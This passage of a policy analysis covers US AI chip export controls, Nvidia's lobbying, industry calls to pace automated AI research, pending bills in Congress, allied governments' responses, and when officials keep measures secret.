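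The backlash could shrink the American lead directly, since much of that lead depends on compute. Texas voters elected a Democrat who promised to halt data-centre construction, even though the state's governor had promoted Texas as the centre of AI development. Companies can build elsewhere, but each delay leaves them with fewer chips for experiments.

### Nvidia's campaign against chip limits

Nvidia has the most to lose from chip controls. When the government restricted its H20 chip in April 2025, it allowed no grace period for existing orders, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of stock that no other customer wanted, according to Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025). Jensen Huang then called the controls a failure and said they had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export control was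 a failure* (2025).

Nvidia lobbied Congress as well as the president. In late 2025 it led a campaign, with White House support, against the Gain AI Act, which would have given American customers priority in buying advanced chips. Congress removed the measure from the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Jim Banks, the measure's sponsor, says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, Trump agreed to allow H200 sales to China.

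Other companies have used the same route. The Brennan Center cites media reports that David Sacks, who had already left his White House job, persuaded Trump to hold back the June executive order on new models. Sacks dropped his opposition once officials shortened the review period. Michael Garcia, a former official at the cybersecurity agency CISA, told the New York Times that technology executives call the president when they hear of a policy they dislike, and that the policy is then changed or dropped. *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* reports that this makes officials reluctant to propose anything.

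The scandal over Huang's relationship with Alice Huang weakened Nvidia in Congress, though not with the president. Trump pressed the board to reinstate him, and the shares rose 31.5% on the day he returned, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia, vows to be 'a better CEO'* (2026). Share price movements that large give any president a reason to listen to the company. But Nvidia has also started to make concessions on location tracking for chips, which an industry group it belongs to had called untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, three days before Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can locate its chips.

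### Calls to slow down from inside the industry

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter focused on preparing for a slowdown, because nobody can enforce one without first being able to measure and verify it.

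Researchers at the Institute for Progress were sympathetic to pacing, but they write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that they are unsure whether its benefits exceed its drawbacks. They favour measures that would have few downsides even if automated research proved harmless, and that would not disadvantage careful laboratories or countries. They also want to extend the lead over China because a larger lead gives the United States more time to manage the risks, so the same policy can both protect a lead and slow development.

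Dario Amodei called for a global slowdown in an essay on 12 September. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run competing companies, quickly supported him. President Trump had already rejected the idea. When a reporter asked him on 10 September whether AI might lead to human extinction, he replied that he was concerned about the "very bad position" America would be in if it did not win. Sacks dismissed similar warnings from a departing Anthropic engineer as a coordinated media operation, and Huang blamed the cybersecurity industry for stirring up fear.

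In November Amodei made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, and would make a laboratory wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Even if all research stopped during each wait, a seven-month lead would be long enough for two 90-day waits. In practice the laboratory could keep working with its older models, so it would lose less time.

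Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself. The charge has some basis, because Anthropic can afford auditors and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor can. But the waiting period would most hurt whichever company had the strongest new model, which is often Anthropic. Congress could reduce large companies' advantage by applying the rules only above a high threshold of capability.

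On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell. The subscribers would have to show that the companies made such an agreement, and public statements by several executives that a slowdown is wise may not be enough to prove it.

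The suit could still discourage companies from coordinating. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies that wanted to slow down together would face the least antitrust risk if the government ordered the slowdown or approved their plan in advance.

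### Bills in Congress

Congress has become more willing to overrule the president on chips. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act 42 to 2 despite Sacks's opposition, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). On 3 December the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill.

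| Bill | Main effect | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Blocks sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months and restricts remote access abroad | Cleared for the defence bill, not yet law |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location or inventory tracking for advanced chips sent abroad | Cleared for the defence bill, not yet law |
| MATCH Act | Limits sales of chipmaking tools to China, including by foreign companies | Cleared for the defence bill, not yet law |
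| Remote Access Security Act | Lets BIS license remote use of controlled chips | Passed by the House in January, not by the Senate |
| FRONTIER Act | Sets federal safety rules for the most advanced models | Introduced in July, under revision |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Outlaws superintelligent AI and pauses advanced development | Introduced in September, not passed |

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the first three have a good chance of passing. The White House can still lobby for changes before the final text appears. Opponents have already softened the MATCH Act, which now lets foreign toolmakers service restricted machines in China if they get American permission. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a November draft of the OVERWATCH Act would have made its ban permanent.

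The FRONTIER Act would affect automated AI research more directly. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, wants companies to disclose and audit their use of AI to build better AI. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes. Trahan's new outline would set a federal minimum and generally leave states free to enforce stricter laws, according to Kasanmascheff (2026) in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

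Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the proposed ban on superintelligence, which would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. The magazine Reason objected that this could make some of today's AI illegal. In November Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

Bills that do not pass by early January expire and must be reintroduced in the new Congress, where Democrats will hold at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republican senators. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses, which would require eleven Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Chip controls could attract that many, but a ban on superintelligence almost certainly could not while Trump opposes a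 slowdown.

### Governments abroad

The November chip rule makes the United States depend on countries that earn money from the trade the rule restricts. Data centres and cloud computing made up more than a third of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the rule could cut Malaysia's 2027 economic growth by 0.19 percentage points in a bad case, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The loss would be small for Malaysia as a whole but serious for data-centre operators with Chinese tenants.

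Malaysian ministers promised to comply, within limits. On 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that he would accept American conditions on American companies, but not conditions that stopped Chinese or other firms from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*). His position may not conflict with the rule yet, because he was talking mostly about chips made in Malaysia and the rule concerns advanced chips that data centres import.

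A willing government may also lack the means to help. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, admitted the same day that his officials did not know who was importing Nvidia's chips. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that he asked Washington for a list of buyers. Supplying it would have little downside for the United States and would probably achieve more than another warning.

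Singapore was more accommodating. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help American officials carry out checks there, though Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. It has less to lose because, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, sales recorded there made up 22% of Nvidia's revenue but only 1% of the chips stayed in the country. In return, Singapore wants continued access for its own companies, and the two governments have begun discussing how to arrange it.

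Close allies face pressure over chipmaking tools. The Dutch company ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Under the MATCH Act, American officials would negotiate with allied governments and, if the talks failed, impose controls on those countries' companies. The threat may produce a quick agreement, but it also gives the Netherlands and Japan a reason to develop tools without American parts.

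The June order on Anthropic's models ended before foreign governments had much time to respond, and the strongest documented opposition came from American lawmakers and a customer. Allies still face a risk after the order's withdrawal because the Commerce Department reserved the right to reconsider (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Allied leaders who demand a say in any future order would probably have public support. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people in Britain and Germany preferred international rules to national ones, while Americans had no clear preference.

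### Which measures draw opposition

A measure's political cost depends on who pays for it and whether they notice. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Measure | Who bears most of the cost | How visible the cost is | How easily a government can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contingency planning | Taxpayers | Low | Easily |
| Chip export controls | Chipmakers, toolmakers, data centres abroad | High, because companies report lost sales | Easily in law, but customers may not return |
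| Controls on access to models | Developers and their users, especially foreigners | Very high, because a product disappears | Within days, but trust recovers slowly |
| Isolating laboratories | Researchers and investors | Low outside the company | Fairly easily, though the money is spent |
| Secrecy about research | Outside scientists, safety researchers, Congress | Low, because people don't know what they are missing | Easily in law, but secrecy often outlasts its purpose |
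| Counterintelligence against staff | Employees, especially those born abroad | High for staff, low for the public | With difficulty, because researchers who leave may not return |
| Emergency powers over compute | Trailing companies and their customers | High | With difficulty once companies have merged their work |
| Sabotage of a rival's project | The rival, then both countries if it retaliates | Low until someone discovers it | Not at all |
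| Agreement with a rival | Leading companies and the country's own lead | High | Easily in law, but the lost lead may not return |

Officials may prefer the less visible measures, since people cannot oppose what they do not know about. Garcia's account supports this, because if executives can kill a policy by calling the president, an official who wants it to survive has a reason to keep it quiet until it takes effect. The White House has also refused to publish its framework for reviewing new models.

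Governments have taken some of their strongest measures in public. BIS published the November chip rule in full, partly because thousands of companies have to know what it requires. Secrecy would not have made the rule more popular with voters, since most of them want to slow China. The letter to Anthropic in June was private, but the public noticed within hours because the models stopped working. A government can keep a measure secret only if few people have to change what they do, so it can hide a wiretap or a sabotage operation but not a ban on a popular product.

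Officials also use secrecy to hide leniency. Export licences are normally confidential, and for months the public did not know how many AI chips the Commerce Department had approved for China. On 19 November Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 export control act to publish the figures. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports that the department had approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips companies asked to export between December 2025 and May 2026. About 31% of the approved chips were for four companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military.

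Few of those chips reached China, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s there. The department could have made this point in its defence months earlier. Instead, critics saw the totals first, and the department then had to explain that its licences followed a published rule with strict security conditions, as Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* describes. Two weeks later, congressional leaders cleared the three chip bills, which would replace some of the department's discretion with fixed limits. The Huang scandal was at its height, so nobody can say how much the disclosure contributed.

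A simple calculation shows when secrecy is a good bet for an official. If exposure makes the opposition *k* times as strong as it would have been to an open measure, and the chance of exposure is *p*, secrecy reduces the expected opposition only when

p · k < 1

If exposure doubles the opposition, the official needs a better than even chance of keeping the secret for secrecy to be worthwhile. The details of the H200 licences stayed private for most of a year, which is a short time in an ordinary trade dispute. In the August 2027 scenario, OpenBrain would make about 20 years of ordinary progress in that time, and voters would learn what their government had done only when it was too late to change the outcome.

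Lawmakers can shorten that delay if they have a right to see the records while a measure is in force. Mast had that right because Congress wrote it into the export control act. The framework for reviewing new models is based on an executive order, so the Democrats who take over the committees in January may need subpoenas to see it.
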